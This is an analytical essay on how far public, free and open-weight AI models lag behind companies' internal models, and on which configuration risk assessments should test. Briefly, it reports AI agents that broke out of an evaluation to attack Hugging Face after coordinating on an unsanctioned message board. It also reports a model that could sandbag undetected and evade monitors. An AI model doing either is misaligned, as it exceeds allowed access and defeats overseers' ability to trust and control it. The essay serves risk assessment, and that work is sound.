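AI companies use new models internally for weeks or months before they sell them. A downloadable model that performs as well usually comes out two to seven months after a model goes on sale, depending on the task and how the gap is measured.

The public can be unable to use a model because its developer keeps it inside the company, offers it only to vetted users, or charges more than most people will pay. Price is the weakest of these barriers. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest simulated network cost $168, which wouldn't deter a criminal gang. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, which might deter one.

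### Models that stay inside the company

The clearest public evidence of what unreleased models can do comes from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model that nobody outside the company could use. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that the papers fall into 372 families of results, which represents progress on roughly 9% of the problems. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026).

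The number of problems attempted, 4,000, is as informative as the number of results, 372. When OpenAI announced ten earlier results in August, Willison (2026) pointed out that it hadn't disclosed how many problems it had tried without success. In October it disclosed both the failed attempts and the computing used. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If the failed attempts took as much, that comes to about 32 hours for each problem with a result. A Pro subscriber could get that much thinking time, but not with this model.

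According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training the model on August 28. Within 24 days, by September 21, it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and more than 100 other long-standing problems. Free ChatGPT users were still talking to GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model of the previous generation.

On September 29 the advisory group, a panel of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, asked AI companies to stop trying hard problems on private models. It said the practice "risks creating a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". OpenAI's release a week later included cost estimates, which the group had also asked for, but the results still came from a private model. OpenAI says it is working to release that model responsibly.

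On November 30, Anthropic published similar work in four papers on lattice cryptography, with results from an internal Claude model. Lattice cryptography is a family of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Its security depends on the difficulty of math problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, as The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026).

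The attack is a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, so it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than exponentially. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack doesn't break the current US standards, but the panel expects the attack to improve. People who rely on lattice encryption therefore have to take account of a model they can't use or test.

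### Models for vetted users

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected security teams, through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. Anthropic expected other models to gain the same ability and wanted defenders to have a head start. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

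The model kept improving while access was restricted, and the April test results were out of date by the middle of May. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that AISI tested a newer version a month after the launch. The newer version completed The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack, in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second network that no model had solved before in 3 of 10.

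Anthropic's own researchers used Mythos Preview too. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither finding affected any system in use.

OpenAI has a comparable project for defenders, called Daybreak. The Chinese company Z.ai also restricted access to its GLM-5.3 model at first. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in mid-August that only selected security partners could use it, in controlled environments. By mid-September, when the US government's AI testing centre published its assessment, GLM-5.3 was open-weight, meaning anyone could download it. Those partners had about a month's head start, compared with several months for Glasswing's partners.

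### Government limits on release

Governments can also delay a release or reverse it. In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers didn't get them back for 19 days. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

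It's hard to tell how much delay the framework has caused since then. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

The developer and the government lose nothing from a delay of this kind because they already have the model. The public gets it up to a month later, while foreign developers can carry on as before. If an open-weight model would have matched an American product 64 days after its release, a 30-day hold on the American product would cut its lead to 34 days.

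### How far behind are models anyone can download?

Open-weight models matter here because once they have a capability, developers can't limit who uses it by charging for access, vetting users or recalling the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private machines without monitoring.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long they take to catch up with closed models, whose weights stay private. The scores come from an index of general ability by Artificial Analysis, and the calculation is simple:

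lag = date the weights came out − first date a publicly available closed model scored at least as high

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model on November 4. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 64 days earlier. No better open model had appeared by December 3, so the lag had grown day by day to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

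Epoch AI found a longer lag in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October, reported that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The estimate uses an index of about fifteen security tests, most of which measure how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack.

Both estimates can be right, partly because they concern different open models. Barry's came out before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were released. AISI has since tested Kimi on simulated attacks, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8. On three new networks, Kimi did about as well as a closed model from June, which came out about five months before Kimi's weights.

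The same open model was about two months behind closed models in general ability and about five months behind in hacking, so much of the difference in lag depends on which skill is tested. Closed models made an unusually large jump in hacking last spring, when Epoch AI placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. Raschka also leaves out models that aren't publicly available. Including a restricted model such as Mythos Preview can lengthen the lag but not shorten it, because it may show that a closed model succeeded earlier.

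The measured lag also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind when the questions are public and eight to ten months behind when they are private, probably because developers can train, deliberately or not, on public questions. On a single public test, the lag can disappear. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

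Lags measured by matching scores can also change a lot with a small difference in score, because the best closed score rises in steps. Suppose the best closed score is 100 from January until June, when a new model raises it to 120. An open model released in July would be six months behind if it scored 100 but only one month behind if it scored 101, because the June model was the first to reach 101. A difference of a month or two between estimates may therefore mean very little.

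| Source and date | Open model | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of the best since January | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attack | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |
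| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Long simulated attacks | About 5 months |

Open models show no clear sign of being about to catch up completely. AISI's estimate of the gap in hacking ability fell from 6–10 months in most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026, and by December AISI thought the gap had stayed roughly the same. Epoch AI's average gap for general ability rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

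Open models tend to be much cheaper than the closed ones they match. In July AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token simulated attack at about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. The attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far.

### From a paid plan to a free account

Few people download a model, so the delay that matters to most users is between the paid and free versions of a chatbot. Measuring that delay requires tracking scores rather than model names, because a new small model can outscore an old flagship.

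The best-documented case began on April 16, 2025, when OpenAI released o3, then its strongest model, to paying ChatGPT users (OpenAI, 2025). Epoch AI gives o3 a score of 147 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. In August, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which scores about seven points higher, and gave free users limited access to it. Free users could therefore use a model that outscored o3 just under four months after o3's release.

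That is the most favourable way to count, because scores like these usually come from a high reasoning effort, and few free users used a reasoning model on a given day even after the launch. The delay was certainly longer for the typical free conversation, but no one seems to have measured it.

The delay varies even more by task now that free users get the smallest model instead of a few messages with the main one. GPT-5.6 Luna became the free default about a month after its model family launched. It nearly matched the flagship on graduate-level science questions, so free users hardly had to wait for that ability, but it was far behind on long genetic analyses.

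Capabilities can reach cheaper models sooner than they reach free users. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score within eleven weeks, but free users still have neither model. Models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card may take longer to catch up. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that they match the best AI within a year.

### How long companies keep models before release

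All these lags start from a release date, which is later than the date when the developer first had the capability. Companies rarely publish that earlier date, but they sometimes reveal it by announcing what a model did:

| Model | Known internal use | Public release | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Rewriting Bun, May 2026 | June 9 | Almost 3 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | Ten research results, published August 1 | Early September | About 5 weeks |
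| OpenAI's mathematics model | Over 100 open problems solved by September 21 | Still unreleased on October 7 | Over 2 weeks |

The Astra dates come from OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which credits "an internal version of Astra", and Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), which reported the release. The true gaps are longer, because OpenAI must have had a working version of Astra for some time to solve the problems and write up the results. A developer also keeps training a model after first using it internally, so the version customers get may be better than the one in the announcement.

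Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a commentary on Chinese AI companies, estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months to release a finished model, and that Z.ai probably takes days. If so, the published lags make Chinese companies look closer than they are, because Z.ai can keep improving its model while an American company tests one it has already finished. The estimate is an outsider's judgement, but the dates for Astra are consistent with it.

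Adding the two delays gives a rough estimate of the full lead. If Anthropic had Fable 5.1 for five weeks before releasing it, as OpenAI did with Astra, then Kimi K3.1 Pro was about 100 days behind Anthropic's internal work, rather than 64. In hacking, the same five weeks would increase the lag from five months to about six.

### How much time the delay gives people to prepare

Every AI product on sale lags behind what its developer can do, and free chatbots lag further. This delay makes the near future easier to predict. GPT-6 Astra went on sale in early September and can take over AISI's hardest simulated network when its safeguards are off. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind in hacking, one will be able to do the same between January and April 2027.

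AISI warned in July that past lags might not hold after a jump as large as last spring's. Since then, Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched a closed June model from after that jump, though neither model completed the hardest network in the comparison. The projection is therefore more plausible, but it could still be wrong in either direction.

Some commentators think restricting access has already stopped being useful. In June, Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that nobody can now keep powerful hacking tools only in well-meaning hands. The claim has held up well as a forecast, but it was premature. In AISI's tests that summer, GLM-5.2, the best open model, kept pace with a closed model from February as far as step 11 of The Last Ones, then stalled.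 Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps more often than not. The restriction was therefore still keeping some hacking capability from attackers, though only for a few more months.

Once an open model catches up, little prevents its misuse. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques didn't work on Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison, but AISI's tests of other open models had similar results, meeting almost no resistance.

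The months before that are valuable only if people outside the company know about a dangerous capability and can prepare for it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview at once, so defenders could start work in April.

Software flaws take time to fix even after maintainers are warned about them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted the AI-found flaws on Anthropic's public list. VulnCheck found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the total had a fix.

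A published fix can even help an attacker. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for the Firefox browser but not yet shipped to users. The model used the fixes to find the flaws and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Just loading a web page could have let an attacker read files on the user's computer and steal saved passwords. GLM-5.3 was months behind the best closed models at the time, but it only had to build an attack before users received the update.

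## Which version of a system should a risk assessment test?

The version to test depends on how the harm would come about. To assess skilled misuse, testers need the strongest configuration an attacker could obtain. To assess a company's own use of AI, they need the models its staff and agents work with, including unreleased ones. To assess harms that ordinary conversations can cause across a large population, they need the free product with its default settings.

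OpenAI already divides its testing roughly this way. For the models added to ChatGPT in August, it ran its safety tests on subjects such as self-harm and sexual content at the lowest reasoning effort, because most people use that setting. It ran its tests of dangerous capabilities at the highest reasoning effort.

### Matching the configuration to the risk

| Risk | Who causes it | What to test | Safeguards during the test |
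|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled misuse | An expert attacker | The strongest model the attacker could get, with the best effort setting, good tools and many attempts | Off, then on |
| Unskilled misuse | A novice with a free account | The free model at its highest effort | Off, then on |
| Misuse of a stolen or downloaded model | Anyone who has the weights | The model after retraining to stop it refusing | Off |
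| The company's own use | An internal agent that exceeds its instructions | The newest internal model, with the permissions it really has | The company's internal monitoring |
| Everyday harm | Nobody on purpose | The default product, in long conversations with realistic users | On |

Deciding what an attacker "could obtain" depends partly on how well the assessor thinks the developer's checks work. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it would at first offer the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a group of testers. An assessor who trusts the process for approving testers would test the version that ordinary subscribers get, but one who thinks a criminal could take over an approved account should test the version that the testers get.

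Novices have a separate row because the free model can be dangerous too. In OpenAI's risk framework, a model is High in biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. OpenAI looks at four tests of practical laboratory knowledge and treats a certain score on each as a warning sign. In August, GPT-5.6 Luna and the larger GPT-5.6 Sol each passed the warning score on three of the four. Luna did far worse than Sol on long genetic analyses, but OpenAI put both models on the same side of the High threshold.

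OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also rates all three sizes of the July family High in both cybersecurity and biology, with safeguards adapted to each model. Results from testing the flagship's safeguards therefore may not apply to the free model.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose people make 10,000 attempts at a harmful task with a free chatbot, each with a 0.01% chance of success, and another 100 attempts with the top tier, each with a 5% chance. The expected number of harmful outcomes is 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1 from the free chatbot and 100 × 0.05 = 5 from the top tier. The top tier accounts for about 1% of the attempts but five-sixths of the expected harm.

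A tester who tried this task 100 times on the free version would have a 99% chance of seeing no successes, and might conclude that the AI couldn't do it.

Suppose that ordinary use of the free product seriously harms one user in a million each week, for instance by encouraging someone in a mental health crisis. With a billion users, that comes to 1,000 people a week. Even the most thorough hacking test of the top tier would not find this problem, because it doesn't involve an attack.

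These counts don't account for the severity of each event. Five successful attacks on hospital networks could do more or less damage than 1,000 cases of bad advice, depending on the attacks and the advice. An assessor has to multiply each count by the average damage per event to decide which risk is larger, and even a rough estimate has to start from the right configuration.

Harms as rare as one in a million are also very hard to find by random testing. If a tester runs *n* randomly chosen conversations and sees no harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. After 4,000 conversations without harm, the rate could still be about 0.075%. At that rate, if a billion people each had one conversation a week, 750,000 of them would be harmed every week. A tester would need about 3 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million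 harm even once.

Risk assessors can get more realistic conversations by reusing old ones. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes how OpenAI replays past conversations, with privacy protections, using a model it hasn't yet released. This gives better estimates of how often ordinary users would run into a problem. It probably works less well for long conversations, because the user's later messages were replies to the old model.

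Most testers instead pick difficult cases, such as users in crisis. That makes faults much easier to find, but the failure rate in these tests no longer measures how often faults happen in ordinary use.

### Elicitation and why a score is a lower bound

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test. A tester might rewrite the instructions, raise the reasoning effort, supply better tools, allow more attempts, or retrain the model on examples of the task. Retraining can also stop the model from refusing, so the tester doesn't mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

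Call the model's success rate with a given method *s(m)*. Its ability at the task is the highest success rate that any method could produce. A tester can try only some methods, so:

best *s(m)* among the methods tried ≤ best *s(m)* among all methods

A test score is a lower bound on a model's ability, provided the score is honest and accurate. A model can score above its real ability if the test questions were in its training data, if it cheated, or if it got lucky in a small number of tries.

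OpenAI says it tests at maximum effort to get "an upper bound of capabilities", and later in the same document calls its results a lower bound. Both descriptions make sense, because maximum effort is the highest setting users can select, but the model could still perform better with longer runs, different agent software or retraining.

Scoring can also hide ability. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 350 questions about problems in virology experiments, each with four to ten statements. The model gets credit for a question only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. A model that judged nine of a question's ten statements correctly would score zero on it, though its answer might still help someone in a laboratory.

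Models also sometimes underperform in tests, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could do so undetected in adversarial trials.

### Safety margins

A model's test score will probably understate what it can do a few months later, as people find better prompts, write better agent software and pay less for computing. Assessors can allow for this by setting their warning threshold below the level of capability they consider dangerous.

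Suppose experts decide that a model is dangerous once it can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks. They expect attackers to have four times the test's budget, or two doublings. At about five percentage points per doubling, roughly the rate in AISI's illustration, that adds 10 points to the model's score. They allow another 8 points for better agent software before the next test. Stricter safeguards should then apply from a test score of 60 − 10 − 8 = 42%. A model that scores 45% would get them even though nobody has seen it reach 60%.

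A wide margin can keep a useful model from the people who defend computer networks, or make the model refuse harmless requests from biology students. The margin should therefore depend on how bad a mistake would be and how quickly the developer could correct it. A model meant for open release needs a wider margin because nobody can recall downloaded weights.

OpenAI used a margin of this kind with Astra. OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before Astra was finished, early test results were strong enough that OpenAI couldn't rule out this level, so it tightened its internal security then. It confirmed the Critical rating when it released the model in September. If OpenAI had waited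 for proof, Astra would have had weaker protection during months of development.

### What companies and laws require

The main safety frameworks focus on severe harms, so their rules lean towards testing the strongest configuration. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required testers to assume that attackers might get around a model's safeguards or steal its weights, so they had to test a version without the safety training that could hide its abilities. They also had to consider the agent software, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the current wording may differ.

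The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes a margin similar to the one in the example above. Google sets alert thresholds meant to show when a model could reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. It tries to give the model suitable agent software for those tests. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, Google also reviews safety before large-scale use inside the company.

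The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes into the most detail about elicitation. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signatories agree to adjust computing, tools, agent software, prompts and training so that their tests don't understate a model's abilities. They must at least match the skills of the attackers they are worried about and the tools that people are likely to use with the model. They must also include a safety margin for later improvements, weaknesses in the tests, and safeguards that people may get around.

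California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law doesn't specify the reasoning effort, tools or budget for these assessments. It does cover unreleased models. The framework must address risks from internal use, and developers must send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months.

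SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, so it wouldn't cover a thousand people harmed in a thousand separate conversations. The EU code asks companies to consider a wider range of risks, including those to public health, but the four it always requires them to assess are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Under these rules, a company largely decides for itself how to test its free chatbot for everyday harm.

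### Testing models inside the company

A model can cause harm before it has any customers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Testing the chatbot on sale would have given little warning, because the danger came from what the agents could do and access during the evaluation.

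OpenAI's framework requires safeguards on a model like Astra even when only OpenAI uses it. OpenAI says versions of Astra must now pass alignment tests and a period of restricted use before staff can use them widely as programming agents. The company encrypts the saved copies of the model and monitors all its tool use, and the monitoring system can page a person to stop the work. OpenAI paused any work that didn't meet these requirements until it did. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

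A test for internal risk should copy the jobs and permissions the model will have. OpenAI did this by simulating more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, in which Astra got about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging, but the drop in flags may overstate the drop in risk. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes get past the company's monitors when told to. If the flags depended partly on that reasoning, some of the drop might reflect misbehaviour that the monitors missed.

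### The free model's own safety report

OpenAI published a system card for its new chat models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), on October 7, the day before free users began to get GPT-6 Luna. As News Wire reported, OpenAI rated both models High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and gave them the same safeguards as GPT-5.6. Both models resisted jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its safety rules) better than their predecessors, but did worse on several tests concerning users under 18.

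The largest concern is emotional reliance, which covers replies that could make a young person depend on the chatbot. Luna's score fell from 0.927 to 0.734, where 1 means every reply was acceptable, so its failure rate rose from 7.3% to 26.6%.

OpenAI says the extra failures occurred because the test is too sensitive to friendly nicknames such as "bro" and "bestie". This may be partly right, but the result would be unimportant only if nicknames accounted for nearly all the extra failures. If they accounted for half, the failure rate would still have more than doubled.

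The 26.6% result is useful for comparing one version of the model with the next. It doesn't mean that a quarter of teenagers' conversations go wrong, because OpenAI chose hard cases for the test and the scores leave out an extra filter that the company applies to replies for younger users.

OpenAI's live data can conflict with its tests. In August, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in long conversations with simulated users who were trying to provoke bad replies, and it did significantly worse on self-harm than the model it replaced. When OpenAI tried the model on real users, it saw no increase in such replies. OpenAI said it would investigate the difference. The safeguards that protect real users could explain it, or real users may rarely behave like the simulated ones. The live trial may also have been too small to detect a change in something so rare.

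### Audits of chatbots with vulnerable users

Outside testers can examine the product as people get it, with its hidden instructions and filters in place. The most direct recent attempt is *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), in which a team from Singapore's media and technology regulator and the research group FAR.AI tested public chatbots in their default modes.

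A language model played six people in a suicidal crisis, from teenagers to an elderly person. Some conversations involved suicidal thoughts, and others an explicit plan. The team collected 960 conversations of 20 turns each, and another language model marked every harmful reply, such as one that agreed life was hopeless or discouraged the user from seeking professional help. These are the results:

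| Chatbot | Average harmful behaviours per conversation | Conversations with five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI and Replika (companion apps) | 12.0–17.4 | 58–95% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0 | 65–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not shown here | 28–43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | 10–23% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.4 | 10–23% |

The ranges in the last column cover different apps and both stages of crisis. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were much safer than the companion apps, but each still gave at least one harmful reply in nearly half of its conversations.

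The differences between the products are more convincing than the exact rates. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour and mostly agreed with them, but the language model may still have applied them incorrectly. The conversations were also set in Singapore, and many included local slang that could affect how a chatbot responds. The results apply to the products as they were from May to July, before ChatGPT's default model changed.

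*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) checked its automatic scoring more thoroughly. The study ran 810 conversations between nine models and simulated users with conditions such as depression, mania or psychosis. The automatic scores agreed with clinicians' ratings about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.41). This supports the scoring, but it also shows how much experts disagree about which replies are worrying.

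The risk grew as these conversations went on. Normally supportive replies could become harmful by reinforcing a person's illness, for example when a chatbot kept encouraging the grand plans of someone with mania. Simulated users without a mental health condition got significantly fewer worrying replies. The choice of simulated user can therefore matter as much as the choice of model, and a test that sends one message from an average user would miss much of the problem.

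Newer models generally did better, except for xAI's Grok. But the newest OpenAI model in the study was GPT-5, and the researchers tested models through an auditing program instead of the consumer apps. Chat products can behave differently from the same models accessed directly, so these results are better evidence of how the harm develops than of how safe any current app is.

Some safety features exist only in the product. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens in August, with alerts to parents when a child may be in danger. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published on October 7, covers more than 4,000 prompts sent before and after the launch and rates the product an "Unacceptable Risk". The chatbot refused explicit sexual roleplay. But the testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent,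 and no parent got an alert.

*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old and talked about self-harm for 15 minutes without setting off an alert. Other conversations lasted up to an hour. The testers got no alerts on at least 13 accounts, which suggests that the alert works less than about a fifth of the time in conversations like these on new accounts. The model behind the free product changed the day after the report came out, so some of the report's other findings may already be out of date. The finding about alerts may hold for longer, because a better model wouldn't necessarily fix the software that sends them.

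### Do strongest-case tests exaggerate the risk?

A common objection to testing the strongest configuration is that testers remove obstacles that real attackers face. In AISI's network test, for example, no defenders responded to the attack, and AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Real attackers also have to pay for their attempts and may go to prison.

Such tests can indeed produce misleading headlines, but the solution is to measure the obstacles separately instead of leaving out the strongest test. A simple estimate multiplies them:

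expected successes = attempts × success rate with safeguards off × chance of getting past the safeguards × chance that defenders fail

Suppose there are 100 attempts and the model succeeds 5% of the time with its safeguards off. The safeguards let one attempt in ten through, and defenders fail to stop half of the attacks that remain. The expected number of successes is 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.25. Higher costs would lower this number by reducing the number of attempts.

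An assessor who tested everything together would find a success rate of 0.25%, or one in 400. This is harder to measure than the 5% rate because most small tests would find no successes. It could also suddenly become wrong if someone published a reliable way around the safeguards, which would raise the expected number of successes tenfold, to 2.5. An assessor with separate measurements could calculate the new number immediately, while one with only the combined figure would have to repeat the tests.

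Separate measurement also makes the safeguards easier to judge. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the model passes only if it withstands every attack in a series, because a real attacker can keep trying. The same logic applies to prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in a web page or file that an agent reads. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If 100 attacks were independent, the chance of at least one succeeding would fall from 98% to 19%. That is a big improvement, but a 19% chance is still far from safe for an agent that handles payments.

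Multiplying the factors gives only an approximation because they affect one another. A stronger model may be better at avoiding the defenders, and an attacker skilled enough to use it well may also be better at getting past the safeguards. If so, multiplying the average rates would understate the risk from the best attackers. Assessors can check this with a smaller test that leaves the safeguards and defenders in place. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers capabilities, threats, safeguards and internal use in separate parts, so readers can see which part of the argument a result supports.

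### What a report has to disclose

A risk report is hard to interpret unless it identifies the configuration and how the testers used it. These details matter most:

| Detail | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and test dates | The same name can cover several versions |
| Access tier, or internal use only | It determines who could have the tested abilities |
| Reasoning effort, tools and agent software | Each can change the result |
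| Budget per attempt, number of attempts and total cost | A rare success can look routine if the report leaves out failures |
| Whether the score was still rising at the end | If it was, a larger budget would probably find more ability |
| Which safeguards were on | A model may be able to do something that the product blocks |
| Who the users or attackers were | Vulnerable users and skilled attackers get different results |
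| How testers chose the cases and scored the answers | Difficult cases can't show how common a problem is |

Two examples from OpenAI's system cards show why this is necessary. In August, OpenAI had to label GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna by month to tell the chat versions from those in Codex and Work. In September, it corrected Astra's results on a health test because the testers had set it up wrongly.

Safeguards can differ between tests that look the same. OpenAI says it tested Astra on its under-18 questions with the protections for that age group in place, while the October scores for Luna came from tests without a filter that younger users get. A reader who didn't know this could attribute the whole difference in scores to the smaller model, when part of it came from the test setup.

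A developer can report this briefly. For example, it could say that it tested the September version of a model at maximum effort, with a code tool and 50 million tokens per attempt. The model completed an attack in 3 of 20 attempts with safeguards off and in none of 20 with them on. Readers would know that the model can carry out the attack and that the safeguards probably help. They could also calculate that 20 failed attempts are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14%, which is too high to call the product safe.
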